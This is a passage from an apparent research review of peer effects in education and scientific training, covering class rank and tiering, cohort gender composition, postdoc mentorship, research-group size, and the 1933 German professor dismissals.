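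This complicates two earlier results. Kenyan pupils just above and just below the line between sections did equally well, which Duflo and colleagues explained by lessons in the lower section being better suited to pupils' level. But the pupils just below the line were also the best in their class, and their high rank alone may have made up for having weaker classmates. In Boston and New York, applicants who narrowly got into an exam school probably joined it near the bottom. Stronger schoolmates may have helped them while their low rank held them back. The net effect on scores was about zero. That is what matters to an applicant, but it does not prove that schoolmates had no influence.

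There is good evidence that rank matters for children. *Top of the Class*, by Murphy and Weinhardt, compared English primary pupils of similar attainment who ranked differently because their classes differed. Rank affected their test scores and confidence in secondary school, where new teachers and classmates did not know the old ranking. *Class Rank and Long-Run Outcomes*, by Denning, Murphy and Weinhardt, found that Texas pupils who ranked higher in third grade were more likely to graduate from college and earned more 19 years later. Higher-ranked pupils may get more attention or come to think of themselves as good students, but the researchers say in UT Austin's *Elementary School Class Rank Predicts Student Outcomes, Economics Study Shows* (2022) that they do not know why the effect occurs.

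### Rank in the Amsterdam tutorials

Able peers and a low rank pull in opposite directions, so a study that ignores rank will underestimate how much able peers help. Bertoni and Nisticò, in *Ordinal Rank and the Structure of Ability Peer Effects*, reanalysed the Amsterdam and Kenya experiments to find out by how much. In a linear-in-means model without rank, they show, the estimated peer effect is

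true effect of able peers + r·d

where r is the effect of a higher rank on a person's results, and d is the change in rank when the peers' average ability rises by one unit. Since r is positive and d is negative, the estimate is too low. Once Bertoni and Nisticò added rank to the model, the effect of a 1 SD rise in peers' average ability increased from 0.05 to 0.15 SD in Amsterdam, and from 0.35 to 0.43 SD in the Kenyan schools that had divided pupils at random.

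Separating the two effects is difficult because a person's rank depends entirely on their own ability and the abilities of everyone else in the group. If researchers controlled for every detail of a group's make-up, they would have no differences in rank left to study. Bertoni and Nisticò controlled for the average and spread of peers' ability, and let the effects of both vary with a student's own ability. They had to assume that no other feature of the group both affected results and correlated with rank. The ideal comparison would be between two equally able students in almost identical groups, where one student has a close rival who scored slightly higher and so outranks them.

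They measured rank from 0 for the weakest member of a tutorial group to 1 for the strongest. Moving from the bottom to the top was associated with 0.56 SD more first-year credits (standard error 0.18), holding fixed the student's own ability and the average and spread of ability in the group. The estimate was 0.51 SD when they gave every group its own constant, which also removes differences between tutors. The effect was clear among men, but about half as large and not statistically significant among women.

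Bertoni and Nisticò then split the predicted effect of tiering into a part due to rank and a part due to peers (their average ability and how similar they are). The table gives changes in credits compared with mixed groups, in standard deviations.

| Arrangement | Students | Total | Due to rank | Due to peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | Lower half | +0.16 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Two tiers | Upper half | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.19 |
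| Three tiers | Lowest third | +0.27 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Three tiers | Middle third | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Three tiers | Highest third | +0.03 | −0.19 | +0.22 |

The lower half of students have an average rank of about 0.25 in mixed groups and 0.5 in a tier of their own. Multiplying this difference of 0.25 by 0.56 gives a gain of 0.14 SD.

These results weaken the claim that tiering helps weak students by giving them similar classmates and lessons better suited to their level. In this analysis, most of their gain came from no longer ranking near the bottom of their class, and the part due to peers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strongest students apparently did benefit from having strong classmates, but their lower rank cancelled most of that benefit.

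However, rank cannot explain why tiering raised the predicted average, so the reanalysis does not undermine this part of the case for tiering. Every group has a top, a middle and a bottom, so regrouping only changes who holds each rank. Essentially all of the predicted average gain of 0.15 SD under three tiers came from the make-up of the groups. The middle third also gained 0.15 SD, with no change in average rank.

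Whether a research programme could reproduce the weak students' gain depends on what trainees know about their group's ability and their own rank. Before their courses began, nobody told the Amsterdam students how able their group was, and the researchers had no data on whether students knew their own rank. Trainees in a group called "foundations" know that another group is called "advanced", so coming top of the lower group may not reassure them much. Bertoni and Nisticò suggest that teachers could tell strong students in a top tier how they compare with the whole intake, and emphasise to weaker students where they stand within their own group. Neither experiment tested this advice.

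### One week in St. Gallen

If strong peers can discourage people, the damage may happen quickly. *The Persistent Effects of Short-Term Peer Groups in Higher Education* (Thiemann, 2018) followed 8,073 students who entered the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland between 2003 and 2012. Before classes began, they spent about 60 hours together in teams of about 16 during an orientation week. The main activity was a case-study competition between teams.

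The university divided each year's entrants by sex and by whether they had needed to take an admission exam. It then sorted each group alphabetically and assigned the names to teams in turn. Students' backgrounds showed no correlation with their teammates' ability, although the assignment was not strictly random. Thiemann did not have ability test scores for every student, so the study measured ability as the first-year grade predicted from background details such as nationality and home region. For two intakes, these predictions correlated at only 0.27 with scores on a short reasoning test. "Able" teammates in this study are therefore students whose backgrounds predicted good grades.

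Moving a student from a team at the 10th percentile of average ability to one at the 90th lowered first-year grades by 0.04 SD. It also raised the chance of leaving before completing the first semester by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 9%. Students in the lowest third of predicted ability accounted for these effects. Their grades fell by 0.14 SD and their early dropout rose by 2.7 points, from a base of 17%. Most of this increase in dropout remained at the start of the second year. Students in the middle and top thirds showed no significant effects in the first year.

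The same move between teams also lowered final grades by 0.08 SD. The clearest loss was 0.14 SD, among students in the middle third. The estimate for the lowest third may be smaller because some of the students most affected by the week had already left. Students from abler teams were also about 3 percentage points less likely to choose business administration, the most popular subject. Strong students were less likely to take two majors. Those who reached the second year took no longer to graduate. The published version, Thiemann (2022), *The Persistent Effects of Short-Term Peer Groups on Performance*, also reports lower first-year performance, more early dropout, fewer business majors and lower final grades.

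A week is too short for teammates to teach each other much economics, so discouragement is a plausible explanation. In surveys of the last two intakes, students from abler teams expected to rank lower at the end of the year and thought they were less likely to pass. But both associations were only marginally significant, and the surveys were voluntary. Students from abler teams also tended to be less overconfident on an experimental measure, but this association was not significant.

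The teams may also have mattered because they determined whom students got to know. Students who answered a later survey averaged 0.68 former teammates among their five closest friends or study partners, compared with the 0.08 expected if the team had made no difference. Only 18% of students replied, but attendance records show a similar pattern. Two weeks after orientation, students shared their chosen economics tutorial with twice as many teammates as expected by chance.

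The harm may come from having fewer weak teammates rather than more strong ones. When Thiemann measured teams by their shares of high, middle and low students, replacing middle teammates with high ones did no significant harm on four of the five main outcomes, while a larger share of low teammates was associated with better results. Weak students may have needed to meet someone else who was struggling. That would fit the case for tiering, but it would also justify mixed groups that never isolate a weak student.

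The St. Gallen results conflict with those from Cape Town, where weaker students gained from stronger dormmates. The difference may be due to the length of contact, since a year in a dormitory allows people to pick up study habits, while a week of competition may be just long enough to notice that others are quicker. Nobody has compared the two settings within one university. A director could easily reduce the risk of discouraging people by starting a programme with something other than a contest.

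### When peers compete for the same reward

A low rank may discourage people even when it has no practical consequences. If a programme gives its best trainees a job or a further year of funding, rank also affects trainees' prospects, and someone who helps a colleague can lose the job or funding to them.

*Class Peers as Competitors and Educators* (Rosenzweig and Xu, 2026) studies this conflict in American high schools, using a national survey that followed students over time and records of where refugee students lived. Its model treats school as a tournament in which students choose how hard to work and also learn from each other. When recognition depends on rank, the model predicts that existing students will work less and be less willing to help classmates if abler students arrive, and that the opposite will happen if weaker students arrive.

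The data matched these predictions. In schools with strong rank-based rewards, high-performing students spent less time on homework when stronger classmates joined their cohort, and they lost the benefit of learning from those classmates that was seen in less competitive schools. Rosenzweig and Xu add in their 2023 working paper that weaker students were largely unaffected, probably because they had little chance of winning the awards. Schools choose their own reward policies, so the more competitive ones may differ from the others in ways that also affect how students respond.

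Able peers hurt the weak students in St. Gallen but the strong students in these high schools, perhaps because the two groups had different things at stake. About a third of St. Gallen's students did not pass the first year at the first attempt, so weak students had an immediate reason to consider leaving. In the high schools, only the strong students were close enough to an award to lose it to a newcomer.

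This is a problem for both ways of grouping trainees. A top tier puts the trainees most likely to win prizes together, where each has the most to lose by helping the others. Mixed groups spread them out, but they still compete if the whole programme shares one set of prizes. In the Sudoku experiment, paying people by rank did not noticeably reduce learning, but the players were competing for a small payment rather than a career. A director can also keep the groups as they are and judge trainees against a fixed standard, as the university did in the chemistry course with randomly assigned partners.

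### Women in Ohio's doctoral programmes

Many doctoral students drop out, even after years of selection. Bostwick and Weinberg's *Nevertheless She Persisted?* examines whether the other people in a student's entering cohort affect that decision. It looks at the sex of cohort members, not their ability, in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) programmes at six public universities in Ohio, and counts economics and psychology as STEM.

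The data come from university records that cover everyone who enrolled, including those who left, whereas many data sets on doctoral students cover only graduates. The main analysis follows 2,513 students who entered 31 programmes between 2005 and 2009. It leaves out programmes that admitted nine or fewer students a year on average, because their students may mix mainly with students from other years. The average cohort had 17 students, and 38% of them were women.

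As Arcidiacono and Nicholson did with medical schools, Bostwick and Weinberg compared cohorts within the same programme. An admissions committee can aim for a certain balance, but it cannot know exactly who will accept its offers, so the share of women rises and falls from year to year. They estimated a model of this form:

chance of finishing within six years = p·F + q·S + r·F·S + programme + year + background

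Here F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and S is the share of the student's cohort peers who are women. The programme and year terms remove lasting differences between programmes and year-to-year changes common to all programmes. The number p is the gap between women and men with no female peers, q is the effect on men of having more female peers, and r is the additional effect on women.

With no female peers, women were 11.7 percentage points less likely than men to finish within six years. This gap narrowed by 2.1 points for every 10-point rise in the share of women, or by 4.4 points for a rise of one standard deviation (about 21 points). The working paper, Bostwick and Weinberg (2018), uses a slightly different sample and gives 11.9 points for the gap and 4.6 points for the narrowing per standard deviation.

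These figures describe the gap between women's and men's completion, and part of the change in that gap comes from the men. For every 10-point rise in the share of women, women's completion rose by about 1.2 points and men's fell by about 0.9, though the men's figure could be due to chance. The SD of 21 points also includes differences between programmes. Within a programme, the share of women typically varied by about 13 points, and a change of that size would change the gap by only about 2.7 points.

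#### Was the variation really accidental?

The comparison would be unreliable if something else changed along with the cohort. For example, a new director of graduate studies might recruit more women and also treat them better. Bostwick and Weinberg found no trend in the share of women within programmes, and one year's share did not predict the next. They also simulated admissions as weighted coin tosses. In 88% of programmes, the actual fluctuations fell within the range that contained 90% of the simulated ones, which is about what chance would produce.

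Changes in the faculty do not seem to explain the result either. Within a programme, the share of women in a cohort was almost unrelated to the share of women among its teachers. The share of women in the cohort one year ahead also had no detectable effect, though this test used only four years of entrants. This makes a general improvement in the programme a less likely explanation, and suggests that women were affected more by the women who entered with them than by those a year ahead.

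#### Leaving or learning

Much of the effect appeared in the first year. Women with no female peers were 7.2 percentage points less likely than men to reach the second year, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of women narrowed that gap by 2.5 points. First-year students mostly take courses together, so the cohort probably has the most influence then. The effect on completion was larger after seven years than after six, which makes it less likely that women with few female peers were merely taking longer to finish.

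Judging by their grades, women do not seem to have learned much more in cohorts with more women. A one-SD rise in the share of women narrowed the gender gap in first-term grades by only 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Bostwick and Weinberg calculate that grades could explain at most a quarter of the effect on completion. Research funding did not explain the effect either, at least at the one university where they had funding data. They suggest that the cohort's climate is responsible, but they did not measure climate and inferred its role by ruling out other explanations.

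This study therefore gives clearer evidence that peers affected who stayed than that they affected what students learned. Staying matters for research skill, because someone who leaves in the first year never gets the later training. But a higher completion rate does not mean the graduates are better researchers.

The result also points to a problem with spreading people evenly. Suppose eight of the forty trainees are women. Putting two in each of four groups of ten gives each woman one female peer out of nine, while putting four in each of two groups gives her three. Taken literally, the Ohio estimates imply that the second arrangement would narrow the gap in completion by almost 5 points in the groups that contain women. But estimates from six-year doctorates may not apply to a short programme, and the Air Force Academy's experience shows the risk of designing groups using estimates from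 unplanned variation. A more cautious conclusion is that a director who balances groups by test score should check whether anyone is left isolated in another respect.

### Productive labmates in France

After the first year, a science student's closest peers are often the other students of the same supervisor. Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022) studied such labmates in *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, using records of 77,143 people who completed STEM doctorates in France between 2000 and 2014. They counted each student's papers from the start of the doctorate until one year after the thesis defence, and found an average of 2.37.

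Students published more when they had a few productive labmates who were early in their own doctorates. The table shows how a student's output differed with each labmate characteristic, holding the others fixed. Citations are averages per paper per year.

| Difference in labmates | Student's papers | Student's citations |
|---|---|---|
| One more labmate | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Labmates further into their doctorates (1 SD) | −0.15 | −0.14 |
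| Labmates publish more papers (1 SD) | +0.23 | −0.26 |
| Labmates' papers receive more citations (1 SD) | +0.05 | +0.45 |

Students tended to resemble their labmates. Students whose labmates published many papers also published more, but received fewer citations per paper. When labmates' work was highly cited, the student's work was too. Corsini and colleagues interpret this as peer pressure, in which students try to match what those around them achieve. The pattern varied by field. In mathematics, for instance, labmates' publications had no clear association with the student's own.

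Labmates may not have caused these associations, because students and supervisors choose each other and Corsini and colleagues had no general measure of students' ability. As a check, they identified students who had taken part in selective mathematics contests at school, but this is a weak measure of ability for most biologists or chemists.

The researchers also measured the labmates' output over the same years as the student's, so shared circumstances, joint papers and the reflection problem could all contribute to the resemblance. For supervisors, Corsini and colleagues avoided these problems by counting only papers from before the student arrived.

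The association with seniority also relies on a rough measure, so it is weak evidence against having experienced students around. Entry dates were missing, so the researchers assumed that everyone had started three years before their thesis defence, which would give the wrong stage for students who took longer. They also counted seniority as zero in any year without labmates, so the measure partly reflects how long people overlapped.

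A study that includes only graduates could miss discouragement altogether. Suppose four students in a laboratory would publish one, one, three and three papers. If strong labmates drive away the two who would have published one paper each, the average among graduates rises from two to three, although nobody has become a better researcher. The Ohio study is more informative on this point because its records include students who left.

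### The choice of topic

Peers can also influence what a person studies. Dai and Xia (2024), in *Peers Matter*, examined 93,790 doctoral dissertations in biology and healthcare completed at 62 universities between 1985 and 2015. Like Bostwick and Weinberg, they used year-to-year changes in the share of women within programmes, but they measured whether a dissertation dealt with women, sex or gender. About 6.4% of the dissertations did.

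When the share of women in a cohort was 10 points higher, women were 0.68 percentage points more likely to write such a dissertation (about seven more per thousand women), while men were 0.18 points less likely. The effects on research topics lasted at least five years after the doctorate, and students' publications from before the doctorate showed no such pattern.

Dai and Xia attribute the increase among women to collaboration and informal contact. The effect was stronger for women who had another woman in the same laboratory. They attribute the decrease among men to competition, because the decrease was much larger where highly cited women were already working on these topics. If so, the same peers can make some people more likely to work on a topic and others less likely.

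The method has two weaknesses. Dai and Xia labelled a dissertation as gender-related if its title or abstract contained any word from a list that included "female" and "sex", so a dissertation that merely mentions female mice could count. Other word lists gave similar results. They also defined cohorts by graduation year rather than entry year. The Ohio results suggest that having few female peers makes women more likely to leave, so the share of women at graduation may partly result from peer influence.

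An effect on which topics trainees choose is not in itself a gain or loss in research skill, since a trainee may do equally good work on either subject. But if several trainees avoid a promising problem because a stronger colleague has already claimed it, the programme could have too few people working on it, even if nobody drops out and grades stay the same.

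## Who teaches research skill in a laboratory

Roommates, classmates and members of a doctoral cohort are usually at the same career stage, but a new student in a laboratory also works with senior students, postdocs and technicians. If these more experienced colleagues do much of the teaching, the laboratory's mix of seniority could matter more to a trainee than its mix of ability.

### Apprenticeship and cascading mentorship

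In the apprenticeship model of laboratory training, students learn mainly from the principal investigator (PI), who shows them how to plan a study, comments on their attempts, and helps less as they improve. In *cascading mentorship*, the PI advises the postdocs, the postdocs advise the senior students, and the senior students show newcomers how to do things. Postdocs typically advise students without any formal duty to teach.

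Suppose a PI has four hours a week for supervision and leads two postdocs and eight students. If the PI divides the time equally, each person gets 24 minutes. The PI could instead spend all four hours with the postdocs, and each postdoc could then spend an hour a week with each of four students. But this takes eight hours of the postdocs' time in total, and the students learn from someone less experienced. If a postdoc has misunderstood how to choose a control group, four students may learn the same mistake.

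Near-peers may also have advantages as teachers. A postdoc at the next bench is there when an experiment fails, and a third-year student still remembers what confused them about the method two years ago.

If students learn research skills mainly from the principal investigator (PI), those with more involved PIs should improve faster. If PIs instead teach postdocs and senior students, who then teach newer students, the newer students' progress should depend more on whether these senior members take part.

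### Four years of writing samples

In *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (2019), Feldon, Litson and colleagues tested these predictions by measuring research skill directly. They recruited 336 students who began doctorates in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014. Some students later left or did not provide the key data, so the analysis covers 297.

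Each year for four years, the researchers asked students for a piece of research writing they had written alone in the previous four months, such as a draft paper, a qualifying exam or a dissertation proposal. Two raters scored each piece blind on twelve skills, including stating testable hypotheses, choosing controls, designing the experiment, analysing the data, considering alternative explanations and recognising the study's limitations. The raters agreed closely, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.97 depending on the skill.

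Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that these scores leave out other skills, such as bench work. A careful study of an unimportant question could also score well.

The researchers described students' progress in two ways. First, they divided students into low, medium and high skill groups each year, and counted progress as positive if a student moved up a group or stayed in the high one. Progress was positive for 37% of students between the first and second years, 24% between the second and third, and only 7% between the third and fourth. Second, they looked for typical paths over all four years. About 35% of students improved steadily, 13% got worse and then better, and the remaining half stayed level or declined slightly.

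Biology students usually join a permanent laboratory at the start of their second year, so the researchers used that year's survey to describe each student's surroundings. Students reported who took part in ten research activities, such as discussing current ideas, designing experiments and interpreting data. They could name seven kinds of people, including PIs, postdocs, senior students and technicians. The table shows which factors predicted progress.

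| Who took part, and in what | Progress predicted | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior students, using research literature | Positive move, years 2 to 3 | 3.85 (1.07 to 13.89) |
| Senior students, laboratory discussions | Positive move, years 3 to 4 | 4.50 (1.39 to 14.58) |
| Postdocs, laboratory discussions | Positive move, years 3 to 4 | 5.14 (1.69 to 15.60) |
| Postdocs, laboratory discussions | Steady growth over four years | 4.20 (1.59 to 11.10) |

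None of the PI's activities significantly predicted students' progress, nor did the frequency or quality of students' contact with faculty. Postdocs' participation in laboratory discussions predicted growth, but their presence alone did not. Feldon and colleagues conclude that cascading mentorship explains students' progress better than apprenticeship to the PI.

In interviews with 82 of the students, nearly half described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors. Eighteen mentioned hands-on teaching in the laboratory and 17 mentioned academic or professional feedback. Thirteen had learned from a postdoc what an academic career might look like, and 13 had received personal support.

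### What an odds ratio of four means

Feldon and colleagues describe students as "over 4 times as likely" to improve when postdocs and senior students joined discussions. Wayne State University's *Study finds postdoc mentors have more impact on student development* repeats this interpretation. But the figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

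Suppose 25% of students without active postdocs improve steadily. Their odds of doing so are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 4.20 gives the odds for students with active postdocs, 1.4, which is a probability of 1.4/2.4, or 58%. Students with active postdocs would then be 2.3 times as likely to improve steadily, not 4.2 times. A base of 25% is plausible because 35% of all the students, including those with active postdocs, improved steadily.

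An increase from 25% to 58% would still be very large, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.59 to 11.10. From the same 25% base, the true figure could be between 35% and 79%.

The difference between odds and probabilities matters less for the positive moves between the third and fourth years, because the two are nearly the same for rare events. But only about 21 of the 297 students (7%) made such a move, and both of the largest odds ratios in the table depend on this small group.

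### Whether the postdocs caused the growth

Nobody assigned the students to laboratories at random, so those already keen on research may have chosen laboratories with lively discussions. Well-funded laboratories may have both active postdocs and better projects. The survey relied on students to report who took part, and those who attended every meeting had more chance to notice. Any of these could make postdocs look more helpful than they were.

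Feldon and colleagues also tested 78 predictors against each of three measures of progress. If none of the predictors mattered, about 12 of the 234 tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. They adjusted their confidence intervals to allow for this, which makes it less likely that all four results are due to chance. But the results vary from year to year. Postdocs' participation in discussions predicted progress between the third and fourth years but not between the second and third, and the theory does not explain why.

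Missing writing samples are another weakness. The share of missing scores rose from 31% in the first year to 57% in the fourth, so the statistical model estimated many students' progress from their other scores. A test found no clear pattern in which scores were missing (p = 0.09), but it could not rule out that students who had a bad year were less likely to submit a sample.

The skill groups were also redefined each year, and the standard for the high group rose. The high group's average score increased by 0.52 points over the four years, compared with 0.10 for the low group. A student could therefore fall from the high group to the medium one without writing any worse.

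The finding about PIs is weaker than the finding about postdocs. The result for PIs was not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that PIs had no influence. If nearly every PI joins the laboratory's discussions, there are few laboratories without an active PI to use as a comparison. PIs may also determine how much the postdocs teach, since they hire the postdocs, run the meetings and decide whether helping a student is a good use of time.

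A second study of different students would help to settle these doubts, but none seems to exist. The same team later followed biology doctoral students into their early careers. ECR Hub's *Trajectories into Early Career Research* lists 23 publications from that project, on subjects such as advisers, laboratory rotations, mental health and inequalities in skill development. Judging by their titles, none of them retests the 2019 result. The closest is *Mentoring Relationships Between Doctoral Students and Postdocs in the Lab Sciences* (2020), which examines how 53 biology students interacted with postdocs. It adds detail about these relationships but does not independently test whether they improve research skill.

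The project also included a plan to test whether doctoral students' research skills predict their later careers. This would show whether the writing scores measure something that matters after graduation.

### Trainees from large research groups

If a PI's time is limited and postdocs do not make up the difference, students in large groups should do worse. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, looked for this effect in the careers of chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. They linked the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, to a publication database. The combined data covered 309,654 scientists and about 9.2 million papers.

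In this study, a trainee's group was everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after the trainee's graduation. For each graduation year, the largest quarter of groups were classed as "big" and the smallest quarter as "small". A trainee "survived" in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years of graduating. The study covered people who had graduated by 1995, to allow for those 25 years.

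In the 1990s, the share of trainees who stayed in academia was 30% to 40% lower for those from big research groups than for those from small ones. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reports that the rates for physics in 1990 were 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones.

Among scientists who stayed in academia, those trained in big groups tended to receive more citations per year and train more people than those from small groups. They were also over-represented among the most highly cited scientists, although this advantage shrank. In chemistry, they held 35% more of the top places than expected from their numbers in the 1960s, and 16% more by the early 1990s. In physics, the excess fell from 38% to 18%.

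The final version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, came out in 2025. It used data on more than 1.5 million researchers and found the same two patterns, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025).

#### Better training or a harsher filter

Survivors from big groups can be more successful even if big groups don't train people better, because more of the weaker trainees may leave. Suppose a big-group department and a small-group department each take 100 trainees. In both, 20 trainees would earn 30 citations a year if they stayed in science, and the other 80 would earn 10. If all of the strongest trainees stay, then at the survival rates from physics the small groups keep 61 people, who average 16.6 citations, and the big groups keep 33, who average 22.1. The survivors from big groups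 average a third more citations, although training had no effect on anyone's citations in either department.

When Xing and colleagues counted all trainees, including those who left academia, trainees from small groups had more citations on average than those from large groups in physics, neuroscience and chemistry. They also went on to train more people on average in physics and neuroscience, but not in chemistry. These averages are more useful to a prospective trainee than the records of only those who stayed, because nobody knows at the start who will stay.

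The lower survival rate also has several possible explanations. Xing and colleagues matched trainees from big and small groups on characteristics such as the mentor's publications and career stage, and trainees from big groups were still more likely to leave. However, they also matched on the trainee's own publications in the first five years, which the group may have influenced, and they could not match on unrecorded differences, such as how many trainees had wanted a job in industry from the start. Someone who leaves to lead research at a drug company counts as a dropout under the main definition, although a definition based on publishing ten years after graduation gave similar results.

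Volunteers' records could also exaggerate the difference. A famous mentor's page may list every former student, while a little-known mentor may appear only because a successful student added the connection. Small groups would then seem to have few dropouts because nobody had recorded the students who left. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and hope that adjusting for mentors' productivity and citations reduces the bias.

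Competition for jobs could contribute too. In a field that is not growing, only one trainee per PI can become a PI on average, so a trainee's chance falls from one in four to one in twelve if PIs each train twelve people over a career instead of four. The economist Donna Ginther found that people in disciplines with large teams had worse prospects of an academic career, as the University of Kansas' *Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* reports.

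#### Competition for the mentor's time

Xing and colleagues think the main reason is that trainees in big groups compete for the mentor's attention. In big groups, the trainees who survived had usually written more papers with the mentor than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. Trainees of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to survive. These results are consistent with mentors having time for only some of their trainees, but mentors may also choose to write papers with the trainees they already expect to succeed.

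This explanation gives the PI a larger role than Feldon and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible if postdocs teach students how to do research while PIs have more influence over the students' careers. A student can learn to design controls from a postdoc, but may still need the PI to put them on a promising project, introduce them to colleagues and recommend them for a job. Neither study tested this division of labour.

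*Local peer communities and future academic success of Ph.D. candidates* (Wuestman and colleagues, 2023) also found that competition was mainly between people with the same mentor. The study analysed 90,264 doctoral candidates in mathematics and measured success by how many doctoral students each later supervised. Candidates who shared a mentor seemed to compete only at the start of their careers, while other local candidates, especially those in the same cohort, seemed to help each other. A trainee may therefore benefit from regular contact with peers in other groups, who do not need the same supervisor's time.

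Mentors in a large group can still have time for their trainees. NERDS, a Copenhagen research group to which one of the study's co-authors belongs, describes itself as fairly large but with several mentors, none of whom is too busy. Xing and colleagues did not examine who worked with whom inside a group, so they cannot distinguish a group of twenty led by one overworked PI from one in which several experienced people share the supervision.

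The evidence from elsewhere does not consistently show that students publish less in larger groups. In the French study of labmates, students published slightly less for each additional labmate, but in the elite economics programmes, having an adviser with more students made no clear difference to publications.

### When the advantage of a large group fades

The most recent large study, *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026), followed trainees during and after their training. It used 239,931 pairs of mentors and trainees in the biosciences, also from the Academic Family Tree, with publication in any of 6,847 highly cited journals as the outcome. It counted papers published up to three years after graduation as part of the training period, because research takes time to appear in print.

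Trainees who published in these journals during training had somewhat more peers under the same mentor (0.13 SD) than similar trainees who had not. After training, the relationship reversed, but the effect was small. The estimates imply that a trainee who overlapped with nine others was about 0.4 percentage points less likely to publish in these journals after training than one who overlapped with four. Among trainees who did publish in them, the one with nine peers would be expected to publish about 3% fewer such papers per year over the first five years and about 7% fewer per year over twenty.

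Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict the finding of Xing and colleagues that survivors from big groups do better. Zeng and colleagues compared people with similar publication records during training. If a large group helps trainees publish early, and early success leads to later success, that comparison removes part of the group's benefit. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a scientist can earn many citations or train many students without publishing more often in these journals.

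Writing papers with the mentor showed a similar reversal. Trainees who published in the leading journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor. After training, those with a larger share tended to publish less in these journals. Over the first five years, those who published any such papers had about 4% fewer for each additional ten percentage points in that share. Relying heavily on a mentor might leave a trainee less prepared to work independently, although trainees who struggle may also need more of the mentor's help.

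Xing and colleagues found that trainees who wrote more papers with their mentor tended to be more successful later, but they measured the number of joint papers rather than the share of each trainee's papers that were joint. A trainee who writes eight of ten papers with the mentor has more joint papers than one who writes three of three, but depends less on the mentor.

Contacts from training may also matter later. Zeng and colleagues looked at the people who had co-authored papers with both a trainee and the mentor, many of whom were probably labmates. Each additional ten percentage points of these co-authors that a trainee kept working with in the first three years after training was associated with 5.4% more papers in leading journals in years four to ten. This could reflect the value of good colleagues, but people also prefer to keep working with someone productive. Zeng and colleagues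 present all of their results as associations, not causes.

### Who produces a laboratory's papers

If postdocs are useful teachers, a PI has to weigh their teaching against their research. In *Bringing the lab back in*, Conti and Liu (2015) measured what different kinds of laboratory members contribute to output by relating the number of each kind in a laboratory to its publications. They used complete staff lists for the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1966 to 2000, covering 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members.

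Postdocs accounted for most of the papers, and graduate students added little to the total. Conti and Liu treated papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* as breakthroughs. Graduate students contributed as much to these as postdocs who had won their own fellowships, while postdocs without fellowships made no detectable contribution. Technicians also contributed to breakthroughs but not to the total number of papers.

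These results come from one elite department and do not establish cause. Postdocs with fellowships had already won a competition, and may have chosen laboratories that were about to do well. The study also measured what laboratories produced rather than what their members learned. A postdoc could write many papers without teaching anyone, or spend months helping a student make a breakthrough that counted as the student's contribution.

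The staff lists also show that the number of postdocs at MIT grew over the period, while the number of graduate students stayed roughly constant. Students therefore had more near-peers to learn from, if the postdocs had time for them. Conti and Liu warn that researchers who reconstruct laboratories from the names on papers can get their membership badly wrong. Studies based on publication records may therefore miss a technician or senior student who taught the newcomers but was named on few papers.

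### Experienced members in a tiered programme

All of this evidence concerns seniority mix or group size, and a director can choose the seniority mix separately from the ability mix. Suppose the forty trainees are tiered by ability into four groups of ten. The director could invite back eight people from the previous year's intake, two to join each group's weekly discussions. The newcomers would still be tiered, but every group would include people who had recently finished the same training.

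The laboratory studies give little guidance on which newcomers to group together. Feldon and colleagues found that students' social and academic contact with peers in their department did not predict growth in skill. But they measured whether students talked to their peers, not how able those peers were, so the finding does not test tiered or mixed-ability training.

The Feldon result suggests that a director should give near-peers something specific to do, because the presence of postdocs alone predicted nothing. The director should also decide which group each near-peer joins. If near-peers choose, they may prefer the top group, much as the civil-service teachers in Kenya seemed to work harder with strong pupils. Eight near-peers who each spend three hours a week with their group for twelve weeks would give 288 hours in total, and most of them would have their own research to finish.

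## Whether colleagues raise the output of working scientists

Peers could matter more in research than in the classroom, where they mainly affect how well a student learns what the teacher already knows. A research colleague may supply an idea or a technique that no lesson would have covered. But peers could also matter less in research, because an established scientist can write to the best person in the field instead of relying on colleagues in the same department. Economists have tested these possibilities using events that suddenly changed scientists' colleagues, including dismissals, deaths and an unusual French system of promotion.

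### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, mathematics departments had lost 41 of their 224 professors. Those 41 had written 31% of the professors' recent papers in leading journals and received 47% of the citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. Most of the vacated posts stayed empty for years.

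*Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010) used these losses to estimate how much the quality of professors affects doctoral students. Because the best students sought out the best departments, the study compared students within each department before and after the dismissals, using departments that lost nobody to account for other changes in those years. It covered the 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their whole careers. The table shows the effect of professors whose work was 1 SD more highly cited.

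| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of professors 1 SD better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote at least one paper that was later cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, but they come from teachers, not fellow students. An eminent professor can also recommend a student for a post, so some of the effect on careers may be due to the professor's influence rather than training.

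### Scientists who lost their colleagues

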